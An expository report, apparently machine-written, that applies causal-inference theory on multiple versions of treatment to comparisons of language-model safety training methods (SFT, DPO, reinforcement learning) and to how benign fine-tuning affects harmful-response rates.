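# Comparing safety training methods when each method has many versions

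## Fine-tuning methods, their versions, and what a causal effect is

Developers use safety training to try to make a language model refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave as they intend. Researchers compare safety training methods by training models with each one and counting how often the models misbehave. But the same method can be applied in many ways, because developers must choose the data, the settings and the order of the steps, and those choices can matter as much as the method. Medical statisticians face the same problem when surgeons of differing skill perform the same operation, and they call it the problem of multiple versions of treatment.

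Take the claim that reinforcement learning makes reasoning models safer than supervised fine-tuning does. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025), in *Beyond SFT*, argue for it with experiments on small open models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. These are their average scores on AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions, where scores run from 0 to 1 and higher is safer:

| Safety training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3-8B |
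|---|---|---|
| None (the released model) | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Supervised, SafeChain data, 1 epoch | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Supervised, R2D-R1 data, 1 epoch | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Supervised, STAR-1 data, 5 epochs | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Reinforcement learning, STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 0.81 |

Reinforcement learning ranks first in both columns, but on the first model its lead over supervised fine-tuning is 0.02, 0.22 or 0.41, depending on which supervised run it is compared with.

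Someone who wanted to act on the claim would have to choose the data, the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model's weights, and the number of epochs, or passes through the data. Jia and colleagues trained for five epochs on STAR-1 but only one on the other two datasets, which are larger and on which longer training had badly hurt the model's reasoning. So the 0.76 and the 0.37 come from different amounts of training as well as different data. Someone acting on the claim would also have to decide whether to train all of the weights or a small added set, whether to do safety training before or after other stages, and whether to keep the model from the end of the run or whichever intermediate copy scored best on some test.

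A *method* is a named training intervention that leaves some training choices open. A *version* is one way of carrying out the method, with the data, the order of stages and the hyperparameters (learning rate, epochs and similar settings) fixed. The *recipe* is everything controllable in a training run, including the *starting model*, the model someone applies the method to.

### The main methods

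Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller, more specific dataset after its main training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the dataset pairs prompts with target responses, often written by experts, and the model learns to reproduce the responses. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) describes safety SFT as the special case where the data consist of refusals and of examples filtered by category of harm.

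Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, making the better response more probable relative to the worse one. The best-known method of this kind, direct preference optimisation (DPO), learns directly from these pairs, without the separate reward model that reinforcement learning from human feedback requires. *Suan* (2026) notes that DPO therefore needs much less compute. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a reward function scores them, and training shifts the model towards responses that score well. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the source of the answers as the key distinction between the two methods, since SFT trains the model on other people's answers and reinforcement learning trains it on its own.

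LoRA (low-rank adaptation) can be used with any of these methods. It freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added matrices, called an adapter. This report treats SFT with LoRA and SFT on the full set of weights as two versions of one method. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead counts LoRA and three other adapter techniques as four separate SFT methods. Both ways of counting are valid, but readers need to know which one is in use because it determines which differences count as effects of the method and which count as variation within it.

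Methods also tend to come with other training steps and particular data. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes how SFT often comes first and another method follows, so "DPO" in practice may well mean DPO after SFT. When Zhang and colleagues train models back towards safety, they use the same datasets for both kinds of method, but SFT gets the question and the safe answer, while DPO also gets the unsafe answer. *SafeEvo* (2026) instead trains SFT on refusals from one dataset and DPO on preference pairs from another. This doesn't undermine its own comparison, which is between ways of updating the weights within each method, but comparing its SFT results with its DPO results would mean comparing datasets as well as methods.

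### How researchers measure harmfulness

The usual outcome is the harmful-response rate, the fraction of a model's responses to a set of harmful questions that a judge marks unsafe. Zhang and colleagues used 1,900 questions and judged each response by majority vote of three language models. This vote had 0.84 agreement with human annotators on a sample.

The choice of judge can change the rate a great deal. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight evaluators to the same 1,040 responses and got rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. Even with a single judge's 1-to-5 scores, the rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or higher counted as successes and 1.3% when only 5s did.

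*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) traces this kind of error to two properties of the judge, its true-positive rate t and its false-positive rate f. If the real rate of harmful responses is r, the expected measured rate is tr + f(1 - r). When t and f are the same for both models in a comparison, the measured difference is (t - f) times the real one, so a judge better than chance shrinks the difference but keeps its direction. When the judge errs more often on one model's responses than on the other's, even the direction can be wrong. The judge and the cutoff are therefore part of the definition of the outcome and must be fixed before anyone can ask what a version of training does. The same is true of the settings under which the model answers. Jia and colleagues found that the unmodified Qwen3-8B scored 0.90 on AttaQ's deception questions with its reasoning mode off and 0.71 with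 it on.

### Potential outcomes

Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, introduce causal effects with a patient named Zeus, who receives a heart transplant and dies within five days. Suppose we somehow knew that without the transplant he would have lived. Then the transplant caused his death. Write Y(1) for the outcome a subject would have under the treatment, and Y(0) for the outcome the same subject would have under the comparison. These are the *potential outcomes*, and the treatment has an effect on a subject when they differ. The average effect in a population is

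E[Y(1)] - E[Y(0)],

where E stands for the mean over all its members. An average can hide a lot. In the invented family of twenty that Hernán and Robins use, ten would die with a transplant and ten without, so the average effect is zero, yet the transplant would kill six people and save six others.

In a training experiment, the subject i is a starting model together with the parts of its training recipe that the method does not change. Y_i(1) is its harmful-response rate after training with the method, and Y_i(0) is its rate after the comparison training. A negative effect therefore means the method reduced harmful responses, whereas on AttaQ higher scores are better. In medicine, researchers can observe only one of each patient's two potential outcomes, and much of causal inference deals with the missing one. With a model, anyone who has the weights and can pay for the training can observe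 both by training one copy each way. It is harder to specify what Y_i(1) refers to.

An assumption called *consistency* links potential outcomes to data: if subject i received treatment a, the outcome we observe is Y_i(a). This presupposes that Y_i(a) is a single value. The statistician Donald Rubin included that presupposition in his stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), which has two parts. The first, *no interference*, is that a subject's outcome does not depend on which treatments other subjects receive. The second, *no multiple versions*, is that a treatment does not come in different forms that lead to different outcomes.

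Imbens and Rubin (2010), in *Causality*, use aspirin to illustrate both interference and multiple versions of a treatment. If we share a room and your complaining prolongs my headache, then whether you take a tablet affects my headache too. If one tablet is fresh and another has lost its strength, then "aspirin" names two treatments, and each of us has three potential outcomes (no tablet, a fresh tablet or a weak one), but the notation allows only two. Rubin called these "unrepresented versions of treatment" in a 1986 paper quoted in *Regression and Causality* (2020). The phrase fits training methods well, because the label "DPO" does not represent the different versions of DPO.

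Interference is rarely a worry when each run trains its own copy of a model, but multiple versions of a treatment are. In *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) treat changes to a training recipe as treatments and regard SUTVA as usually satisfied by construction in controlled training experiments. That seems right for a treatment like "halve the learning rate in this recipe", which specifies everything, but doubtful for "apply DPO", which leaves much of the recipe open.

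### Writing the version down

*Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernan, 2011) solves this problem by including the version in the notation. In slightly simplified form, Y_i(a,k) is the outcome for subject i under treatment a in version k. If treatment 1 is surgery and three surgeons at a hospital perform it, a patient has the potential outcomes Y(1,1), Y(1,2) and Y(1,3). Each treatment has its own set of versions, which matters for training because many choices apply to only one of the methods being compared. DPO has a setting for how closely the model must stay to a reference model, reinforcement learning needs a source of reward, and SFT needs target responses. Jia and colleagues used the same prompts for reinforcement learning as for SFT on STAR-1, which removes one difference between the methods, though no design could remove all of them.

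Consistency now takes a more modest form: if subject i received treatment a in version k, then the observed outcome is Y_i(a,k). A *version-specific effect* compares one version of the method with one version of the comparison,

E[Y(a,k)] - E[Y(a*,k*)],

where a* is the comparison treatment and k* one of its versions. The three margins of 0.02, 0.22 and 0.41 are estimates of three such effects, for one starting model.

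To drop the k again and speak of Y(a), one needs a further assumption, which VanderWeele named *treatment-variation irrelevance*:

Y_i(a,k) = Y_i(a,k') for every subject i, every treatment a and every pair of versions k and k'.

The versions may differ to any degree in how they are carried out, provided that each subject would have the same outcome under all of them. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) stresses that this condition concerns potential outcomes, not observed ones. It also mentions that even different starting times can count as versions, which in training would correspond to the order of stages.

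VanderWeele and Hernan add that versions can be irrelevant for one outcome and matter for another. In Jia and colleagues' results, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 91.05% on MATH500, a mathematics test, after SFT on SafeChain and 91.80% after SFT on STAR-1. The two are practically the same treatment for someone who cares only about mathematics, but they were 0.39 apart on AttaQ.

The assumption sometimes nearly holds for safety as well. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) applied DPO after SFT, using data files labelled benign-first, harmful-first and interleaved. For each of the three starting models with directly measured results for all the files, the scores on harmful prompts stayed within one point of each other. Whether adding DPO raised or lowered the score depended on the starting model. The score rose from 92.8 to about 96 on a Llama model and fell from 92.8 to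 between 85 and 86 on a small Qwen model.

### Seed, version and starting model

Two training runs under the same method's name can thus end in different places for three reasons, which call for different responses.

The *seed* is the number that fixes a run's random elements. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), it sets only the initial values in the LoRA adapter and the order of the training data. Runs that differ only in seed are *repeats* of one version. Their results can still differ noticeably. That study found the variation from training to be about twice the sampling error that people usually report. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the same data and settings gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. A margin of 0.02 between reinforcement learning and the best SFT run looks small beside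 that difference, though the comparison is rough because the model and benchmark were different. Researchers seldom check how much results vary by seed, because repeats are expensive. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) criticizes this and uses three seeds.

Hernán and Robins have a place for this kind of randomness. Zeus might have a 90% chance of dying with the transplant rather than a fixed fate, and his potential outcome is then a probability distribution. In the same way, Y_i(a,k) for a training run is best read as a distribution over seeds, and its mean is what repeats estimate. (König and colleagues count the seed as part of the recipe. Keeping it separate makes it easier to say what a repeat is.)

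Variation between *versions* is the variation in those means across different data, hyperparameters or orders of stages. More repeats will not average it away. Unlike a seed, a version is a choice a developer can sensibly make.

The *starting model* is the subject, and a training method can help some models more than others, just as a drug helps some patients more than others. SFT on STAR-1 raised the AttaQ score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by 0.39 but that of Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview, an IBM model of a different design, by only 0.02. Jia and colleagues suspect that this is because STAR-1 was distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so its reasoning resembles what DeepSeek-derived models already write. If they are right, whether STAR-1 is a good version of SFT depends on the starting model.

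Whether a factor belongs to the seed or the version depends partly on how the training is designed. For example, data order is part of the seed if the training code shuffles the examples at random, and part of the version if someone decides to put the benign examples first.

### The comparison has versions too

The control arm can also have several versions. "Leave the released model alone" has only one, once the settings for the test are fixed. But "no safety training" might also mean fine-tuning on an equal amount of harmless data, and "standard training" can mean whatever a given team does as standard. In the claim about reinforcement learning, SFT is the control, and its versions on Qwen3-8B score from 0.49 to 0.78. The untouched model scored 0.73, so one version of the control was a good deal worse than leaving the model alone.

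VanderWeele and Hernan point out that a treatment may beat the control on average, given the versions people currently use, even though some version of the control would beat some or even all versions of the treatment. This could happen if people rarely use the best version of the control. A weakly tuned baseline in a machine learning paper would be an example of this.

### Why randomisation does not help

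Randomising which method each model receives does not determine which version of that method is used. Suppose a laboratory takes a hundred starting models and flips a coin for each to decide between DPO and SFT. The coin makes the two groups alike on average, so neither method starts with safer models. But the engineers still have to choose a dataset and a learning rate for DPO, and they will probably use their defaults. A second laboratory with other defaults could run the same experiment just as carefully and get a different result without either laboratory having made a mistake. Testing more models would make both estimates more precise, but it would not remove the difference caused by the defaults.

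In *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing*, Feder, Keith and colleagues (2021) explain that random assignment guarantees that treatment is independent of the potential outcomes and that every subject could have received either treatment, but not that the consistency assumption holds. In their example, a forum tests whether a female icon on a post reduces the number of "likes". If the icon comes in red and blue, with different effects, and nobody records the colour, then "the effect of the female icon" is undefined even though the icon was randomised. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (2025) describes the main problem similarly, saying that what the experimenter randomly assigned may not be precisely the treatment.

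Imbens and Rubin suggest two ways to handle aspirin tablets that differ in strength. The first is to list the weak and strong tablets as separate treatments. For training methods, this means comparing individual versions instead of named methods. The second is to redefine the treatment as taking a tablet at random from the supply. This gives a single well-defined treatment with a single average effect, but only for someone who knows what the supply contains. For a training method, that means knowing which versions are in the supply and how often each one comes up.

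## Surgery by several surgeons: what an average over versions measures

A patient's result depends on which surgeon the patient happens to get, just as it depends on which tablet comes out of a supply of aspirin. In a 2011 working paper and a 2013 article in the *Journal of Causal Inference*, VanderWeele and Hernan work out what an average over such versions of a treatment means. In one of their examples, a health service whose surgeons differ in skill wants to compare surgery with radiation for cancer patients.

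VanderWeele and Hernan give several reasons why it may not be possible or useful for the health service to count each surgeon as a separate treatment. The hospital may have no record of who operated on whom, or too few patients per surgeon. A patient who can't choose the surgeon mainly needs to know how surgery turns out in general. And the best surgeon doesn't have time to do every operation, so the health service also needs a figure that covers the others.

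### The effect of one surgeon

If we write b for the comparison treatment and m for its version, the version-specific effect of surgery by surgeon k is

E[Y(a,k)] - E[Y(b,m)].

Suppose half of all patients have mild disease and half have severe disease. Surgeon 1 saves 90% of the mild cases and 70% of the severe ones, while surgeon 2 saves 85% and 60%. Doctors know that surgeon 1 is better with both kinds of patient, so they send surgeon 1 more of the severe cases. As a result, 80% of surgeon 1's patients have severe disease, compared with 20% of surgeon 2's. The raw survival rates are then 74% for surgeon 1 and 80% for surgeon 2, so surgeon 2 wrongly appears better.

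To correct for this, VanderWeele and Hernan use a standard formula:

E[Y(a,k)] = Σ_c E[Y | A = a, K = k, C = c] Pr(C = c).

A and K are the treatment and version that a patient actually received, C stands for the patient's characteristics (here, severity), and the vertical bar means "among those with". The formula averages a surgeon's survival rates across levels of severity, weighting each rate by how common that level is among all patients. This gives a survival rate of 80% for surgeon 1 and 72.5% for surgeon 2. If radiation's survival rate is 75% after the same correction, surgery by surgeon 1 is 5 percentage points better than radiation, and surgery by surgeon 2 is 2.5 points worse.

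The formula works only if C includes every characteristic that affects the outcome and also influences which treatment or surgeon a patient gets. Formally, Y(a,k) must be independent of A and K among patients with the same C. Each kind of patient must also have some chance of getting each treatment and surgeon. *Standardized survival probabilities and contrasts between hierarchical units in multilevel survival models* explains that this condition means any surgeon and any hospital could, in principle, treat any patient in the study. If surgeon 2 never accepted severe cases, there would be no survival rate for severe cases under surgeon 2 to put into the formula. Finally, the data must show which surgeon operated on each patient.

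In training, C would include properties of the starting model. If engineers keep their most careful version of DPO for the models that are hardest to make safe, a raw comparison will make that version look worse than it is.

### The effect on patients who had surgery

We could instead ask how much surgery helped the patients who had it, with the surgeons they had. This is the *effect of treatment on the treated*:

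E[Y(a,K) | A = a] - E[Y(b) | A = a].

The capital K means that the surgeon can differ from patient to patient. VanderWeele and Hernan show that this effect equals

E[Y | A = a] - Σ_c E[Y | A = b, C = c] Pr(C = c | A = a).

The term before the minus sign is the average outcome of the surgical patients, which the hospital can calculate without knowing who operated. The other term estimates how the same patients would have done without surgery. It uses the outcomes of patients who had no surgery, weighted to match the surgical patients in severity.

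This formula requires weaker assumptions than the one for a single surgeon, because C only has to make the two groups comparable in how they would do without surgery. But the comparison treatment must have only one version, since otherwise Y(b) is not a single value. "No surgery" may meet this condition, but radiation probably doesn't, because its dose and schedule can vary.

Liver transplants are a practical example, since donated livers differ in quality. According to *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources*, an earlier method by Gong and Schaubel avoided this difficulty by estimating the benefit only among people who had received a transplant. Their survival afterwards was already in the data, whatever the quality of the liver they received, so Gong and Schaubel only had to estimate how long these patients would have survived without a transplant.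 Going without a transplant has only one version.

This effect is often easy to estimate for training methods. If the alternative is to leave the released model unchanged, researchers can test each model before and after training and average the changes, without knowing which version each team used. But if the alternative is SFT, they have to specify which version of SFT each model would otherwise have received.

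### The effect on everyone

The *overall effect* compares a world in which everyone has surgery with one in which everyone has the alternative. Some people in the population never had surgery, so to define this effect we need to imagine which surgeon they would have had. VanderWeele and Hernan write K(a) for the version a person would receive if given treatment a. For people who did have surgery, K(a) is their actual surgeon. The overall effect is

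E[Y(a,K(a))] - E[Y(b,K(b))].

They assume for simplicity that each person would have had one particular surgeon, though similar results hold if chance partly determines which one.

To estimate the overall effect, we need to consider another set of characteristics, W. These influence which treatment people get, or which version, but affect the outcome only through the treatment and version. Their example is a patient's health plan, which may affect both whether the patient has surgery and who operates, without otherwise affecting the patient's health. The formula is

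Σ_{c,w} E[Y | A = a, C = c, W = w] Pr(C = c, W = w) - Σ_{c,w} E[Y | A = b, C = c, W = w] Pr(C = c, W = w).

This is the usual adjustment for characteristics, with W added to C. It requires that, among patients with the same C and W, those who had surgery and those who did not would do equally well on average if all of them had surgery, each with the surgeon who would have operated on them. The same must hold for the alternative treatment. Each combination of C and W must also include some patients who had surgery and some who had the alternative.

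K doesn't appear anywhere in the formula, so no one needs a record of the surgeons. To see why, take the surgical patients with some particular severity and health plan. Their average outcome is

E[Y | A = a, c, w] = Σ_k E[Y | A = a, K = k, c, w] Pr(K = k | A = a, c, w).

The right side weights each surgeon's average by the share of these patients that the surgeon operated on. But we can get the left side by averaging the patients' outcomes directly. If one surgeon operated on 60 patients and another on 40, the average over all 100 already gives the surgeons weights of 60% and 40%.

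The weights are right for the whole population only if the other people with the same characteristics would have gone to the same surgeons in the same proportions. This is why we need to know the health plan. VanderWeele and Hernan give a numerical example with two surgeons and two health plans, each with half the population. I will call the outcome survival, though they don't specify what it is:

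| | Plan 0 | Plan 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Members who have surgery | 20% | 60% |
| Operations by surgeon 1 (70% survive) | 42% | 72% |
| Operations by surgeon 2 (90% survive) | 58% | 28% |
| Survival after surgery | 81.6% | 75.6% |
| Survival without surgery | 50% | 50% |

If everyone had surgery, the two plans would count equally and 78.6% would survive, so the overall effect of surgery is 28.6 percentage points. But three-quarters of the people who have surgery belong to plan 1, which relies more on the less successful surgeon, so the survival rate among surgery patients is 77.1%. Comparing all surgery patients with the people who did not have surgery would give an effect of 27.1 points. Calculating the difference within each plan and averaging the two gives the correct 28.6.

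The health plan confounds this comparison even though it has no effect of its own on survival. An analyst who looked only for characteristics that make patients healthier or sicker would miss it.

The 27.1 points is the correct effect for the patients who had surgery, because not having surgery has only one version in this example. It is wrong as an estimate for everyone, because the people who did not have surgery would have gone to surgeon 2 more often.

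A randomised trial assigns treatment by chance, so treatment and version have no common causes. We can then estimate the overall effect from the difference in outcomes between the two groups, without data on surgeons or health plans.

### Regimes and policies

VanderWeele and Hernan call a treatment together with a version a *regime*. They call a treatment together with the rule that determines which version people get a *policy*, even if no one knows the rule. For example, "surgery by surgeon 2" is a regime, and "surgery by whichever surgeon the hospital assigns" is a policy. Version-specific effects compare regimes, while the overall effect compares only the policies in place during the study.

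A patient who can choose the surgeon should compare regimes, while one who has to accept whoever is available should compare policies. A policy's effect can change even when the treatment and each surgeon's skill stay the same. If surgeon 2 retires and surgeon 1 takes over all the operations in the example above, the overall effect drops from 28.6 points to 20.

Yoshikawa and Kawano (2026), in *Identification and Estimation under Multiple Versions of Treatment*, agree that an average over versions has a coherent meaning and may be enough for people who aren't interested in the versions. But they point out that it can hide large differences between versions, and that policymakers often want to know which version works best and whether any are harmful. They propose a statistical model for estimating these differences when no one has recorded the versions.

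### Setting the mix of versions in advance

Instead of accepting the current mix of versions, we can choose one and ask what its effect would be. If g(k) is the share of patients we would send to surgeon k, whatever their characteristics, the average outcome is

Σ_k g(k) E[Y(a,k)].

In the health-plan example, sending half of all patients to each surgeon would give 80% survival, which is 30 percentage points higher than with no surgery. Sending everyone to surgeon 2 would give 90%, if surgeon 2 could treat that many patients. To calculate either figure, the hospital needs separate results for each surgeon, and therefore a record of who operated.

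The mix can also depend on the patient. VanderWeele and Hernan discuss a 2008 study by Taubman and colleagues, which asked how much coronary heart disease there would be if everyone exercised for at least 30 minutes a day. This treatment has many versions, because people can exercise for 30 minutes, 31 minutes and so on. Taubman and colleagues considered two ways to bring it about, which they called threshold and representative interventions. In a threshold intervention, everyone who exercises less than 30 minutes goes up to exactly 30, and everyone else continues as before. In a representative intervention, each person below the threshold is given the exercise time of a randomly chosen person with the same characteristics who already exercises at least 30 minutes. Everyone meets the target in both cases, but the representative intervention involves at least as much exercise and usually more,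 so it could have a different effect on heart disease.

Neither intervention necessarily shows what would happen if people who exercise little decided to exercise for at least 30 minutes. Suppose people who live near a park are more likely to exercise and also tend to exercise for longer. Those without a park nearby might then exercise for less time than current exercisers, even if they meet the target. To estimate how long they would exercise, we would need data on parks as well as on the characteristics that affect heart disease directly. Parks would be part of W, like the health plans. The same problem arises with a training method, because the teams that don't yet use it may carry it out differently from those that do.

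VanderWeele and Hernan also apply this idea to differences in medical care by race. Black and white patients might be equally likely to receive a treatment but get different versions of it. Their example is low-volume ventilation for acute respiratory distress, where the quality of monitoring could differ. We could then ask how much better black patients would have done if their monitoring had been as good as that of otherwise similar white patients. Likewise, we could ask how a small team's models would turn out if it used a large team's training settings.

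### When the version comes first

So far, the treatment has come before the version, since a patient must be assigned to surgery before being assigned a surgeon. Sometimes the version comes first. A researcher may record how many minutes people exercise and later divide them into those who do at least 30 and those who do less. The minutes are the version K, and "exercises at least 30 minutes" is a label A that the researcher puts on some values of K.

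VanderWeele and Hernan say that exercise could reasonably be classified either way, because someone might first decide to exercise for at least 30 minutes and then decide how long to continue. Loneliness is a clearer case because the version comes first. Many different events can make a person lonely, and the label "highly lonely" comes afterwards.

When the version comes first, the adjusted difference between the two labels equals

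Σ_{c,k} E[Y(k) | C = c] Pr(K = k | A = 1, C = c) Pr(C = c) - Σ_{c,k} E[Y(k) | C = c] Pr(K = k | A = 0, C = c) Pr(C = c).

We can read this as the result of an imaginary randomised trial. Each person in one group gets a version drawn at random from those that similar people with the label received, and each person in the other group gets one drawn from those that similar people without the label received. This reading is valid only if C includes all the common causes of the version and the outcome.

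VanderWeele and Hernan illustrate this with data on 229 older adults in Chicago. They labelled participants as lonely if they scored above 35 on a loneliness scale from 20 to 80. After adjustment for earlier loneliness, earlier depression and other characteristics, the lonely participants later scored 2.44 points higher than the others on a depression scale from 0 to 60 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 4.85). If the adjustment was sufficient, which VanderWeele and Hernan doubt, we would find the same difference in a trial, impossible in practice, that gave one group random loneliness scores from above 35 and the other group random scores of 35 or below.

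VanderWeele (2022), in *Constructed Measures and Causal Inference*, shows that the same interpretation holds even when the version doesn't fully determine the label, as long as the label gives no further information about the outcome once we know the version and the person's characteristics. He cautions that if we don't know what the versions are, we can't say precisely what the estimate means or run the imaginary trial, and it is hard to judge whether we have adjusted for the right things. The estimate's meaning also depends on what we adjust for, because fixing some characteristics may rule out some of the versions.

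His main example is social integration, which researchers often measure by adding up answers to several questions. One study of 76,362 nurses used an index that combined attendance at religious services, participation in community groups, number of close friends and marital status. Nurses in the top quarter of the index had a 21% lower rate of coronary heart disease than those in the bottom quarter. When the researchers looked at each part separately, attending services more than once a week was associated with an 18% lower rate, but the other parts showed little or no association. So even if the association is causal, telling people to make more friends because "social integration prevents heart disease" might not lower their risk.

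Lundberg (2019), in *Versions of Treatment*, gives other examples of such labels from sociology. "Works more than 50 hours a week" covers many different working weeks, and "completed college" covers many institutions and subjects. He warns that when a treatment seems to affect groups differently, the groups may have received different treatments. For instance, if DPO seemed to help large models more than small ones, that might be because engineers use a different version on large models.

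Labels also come last in some comparisons of training methods. A team planning an experiment usually picks DPO first and its settings afterwards, as with surgery. But suppose a researcher collects finished models and labels each one "safety-trained" if its training data contained at least a thousand refusals. The developers chose datasets, not whether a model would be "safety-trained", so the researcher would have to adjust for whatever influenced the choice of dataset and also affected how harmful the model turned out to be.

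### Careful and careless training runs

The surgeon example carries over directly to training methods. All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that method A leaves a model with 4% harmful responses in its careful version and 12% in its careless version, while method B always gives 8%. If a share p of A's runs are careful, A's average is

4p + 12(1 - p) = 12 - 8p per cent.

A averages 6% and beats B if 75% of its runs are careful, but it averages 10% and does worse than B if only 25% are. The two methods tie when half of A's runs are careful. Two laboratories with different defaults could therefore disagree even about which method is better.

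A developer who is sure they will use the careful version can ignore p and compare 4% with 8%. A regulator who can require method A but can't check how carefully companies apply it needs to know what p would be under the requirement.

Now add a common cause of method and version. Suppose there are a hundred teams and each trains one model. Half the teams are large and always careful, and half are small and always careless. Fifty teams choose A, and 80% of those are large:

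| | Teams using A | Teams using B | Harmful responses with A | Harmful responses with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large teams | 40 | 10 | 4% | 8% |
| Small teams | 10 | 40 | 12% | 8% |
| Average over the runs that took place | | | 5.6% | 8% |
| Average if all 100 teams used the method | | | 8% | 8% |

If every team used A, half the runs would be careful and half careless, and the average would be 8%, the same as for B. The runs that actually used A average 5.6%, which makes A look better than B. Team size plays the same role as the health plan did. It influences which method a team uses and how carefully the team applies it, but doesn't otherwise affect the model. Adjusting for team size gives the right answer, since A is 4 points better than B in large teams and 4 points worse in small ones, and these differences cancel out.

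The teams that chose A would have had 8% harmful responses with B, so A reduced their rate by 2.4 points on average. But if the other fifty teams read about this result and switched to A, their average would rise from 8% to 10.4%, because forty of them are small. They would have made their models more harmful by relying on a result that was true only of the teams that had already chosen A.

If the teams had recorded which runs were careful, a researcher could compare 4% and 12% with B's 8% without knowing team size. This assumes that team size matters only through the choice of method and the care taken. If large teams also have safer starting models, the researcher has to adjust for the starting model even when comparing individual versions.

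Randomising which of the hundred teams used A would help, because about half of A's runs would then come from large teams and its expected average would be 8%. But this result would apply only to a population with the same mix of teams. If three-quarters of the teams in the trial were large, A would average 6%, and the trial would correctly find that A was better than B for that mix of teams.

Engineers may also change the version partway through training. Suppose method A makes some runs unstable and the engineers respond by lowering the learning rate. The instability is then an effect of the method that influences the version, and it might also make the final model more harmful. VanderWeele and Hernan show that we can still estimate the method's overall effect without a record of versions. But to estimate the effect of a particular learning rate, we would also need data on the instability.

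VanderWeele and Hernan also mention treatments that continue over time, where the version used at one stage can influence which treatment comes next. For example, a team might add DPO because a careless round of SFT went badly. If the careless SFT also affects the final model directly, researchers estimating the effect of DPO need to know which version of SFT came before it. VanderWeele and Hernan leave the full theory of such cases to later work.

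They warn that even with a sound estimate of the overall effect, saying a treatment is "on average better than control" is ambiguous, because the claim always refers to the way versions are currently assigned. With the invented numbers, "A is better than B" would be true while mostly careful teams used A, but would become false if enough careless teams adopted it, even though neither method had changed.

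## Does ordinary fine-tuning make models less safe?

Companies often fine-tune released chat models on their own harmless data, such as arithmetic problems or answers to customers. Many researchers think this makes the models more willing to comply with harmful requests. But there are many versions of fine-tuning, and studies that seem to disagree about its effect have often used different ones.

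Most later studies start from the evidence in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). Qi, Zeng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for one epoch on either Alpaca or Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with answers. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions, and GPT-4 rated every response from 1 to 5. For Llama-2, the share of responses with the worst rating rose from 0.3% to 16.1% after training on Alpaca and from 0.6% to 12.1% after Dolly. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, it rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% after Dolly.

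Qi and colleagues also tried other settings for Llama-2 on Alpaca. The batch size is the number of examples that go into each update of the weights:

| Learning rate | Batch of 16 | Batch of 32 | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 23.6% | 20.6% | 15.8% | 16.1% |
| 0.00005 | 46.4% | 37.9% | 31.5% | 34.2% |

All eight versions made the model less safe, but the worst led to almost three times as many harmful responses as the mildest. The headline figure of 16.1% comes from Meta's recommended settings, which are near the mild end. We can't tell from the table whether small batches are harmful in themselves, because the models in the left-hand column also had far more updates. One pass through about 50,000 examples takes roughly 3,100 updates with batches of 16 and only 390 with batches of 128.

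The dataset was also only one of many possible versions. Qi and colleagues removed 1,902 safety-related examples from Alpaca to imitate a developer who takes no precautions. When they mixed 250 safety examples back into the data for GPT-3.5 Turbo, its harmfulness rate was 21.8% instead of 31.8%. Adding 1,000 examples gave 22.1%, no improvement over adding 250.

### Seeds, data and trained weights

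A single fine-tuning run could make a model look harmful by chance. To measure how much results vary between runs, Fraser and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on equal-sized samples of Alpaca and Dolly. They used five seeds for each model and dataset pair and saved a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each of five epochs. Including a follow-up experiment on the Llama model, they had 150 checkpoints. Their harmfulness score is the fraction of 440 harmful requests that a model fulfils.

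Fine-tuning raised the score substantially in all four pairings. The gap between 0.73 and 0.82 mentioned earlier was for the Llama model after four epochs on Dolly. Part of that gap may come from random sampling of the model's answers rather than from training. In these experiments, the seed changed the size of the effect but not its direction.

In the follow-up experiment, Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from Alpaca and Dolly but had Llama-3.2-1B write the answers, then trained the model on them with the same settings as before. This reduced safety far less than training on the original answers, which Databricks employees had written for Dolly and an older OpenAI model had written for Alpaca. After one epoch on its own Dolly answers, the model was safer than before training, and by the end it was only slightly less safe. Fraser and colleagues conclude that the harm comes mainly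 from how new the content is to the model, not from the weight updates themselves. The model's own answers also carry over some of its cautious manner, which could help keep it safe.

Other harmless datasets can do just as little damage to a model's safety. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) got harmful responses to 15.96% of harmful prompts after training on Dolly and 18.46% after Alpaca. After training on ORCA, another instruction dataset, they got 0.0% with 15,000 examples and 0.19% with 50,000. ORCA resembled a public safety dataset more closely than Dolly and Alpaca did, but the resemblance was so faint that Kim and colleagues doubt it fully explains the difference.

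The training objective can matter as much as the data. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the base version of OLMo 3, an open model, gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of harmful requests. Further training by reinforcement learning alone moved this rate in both directions, from as low as 10.3% with an instruction-following objective to as high as 55.7% with a general one. These versions started from a base model, which, unlike a released chat model, has no safety training to lose.

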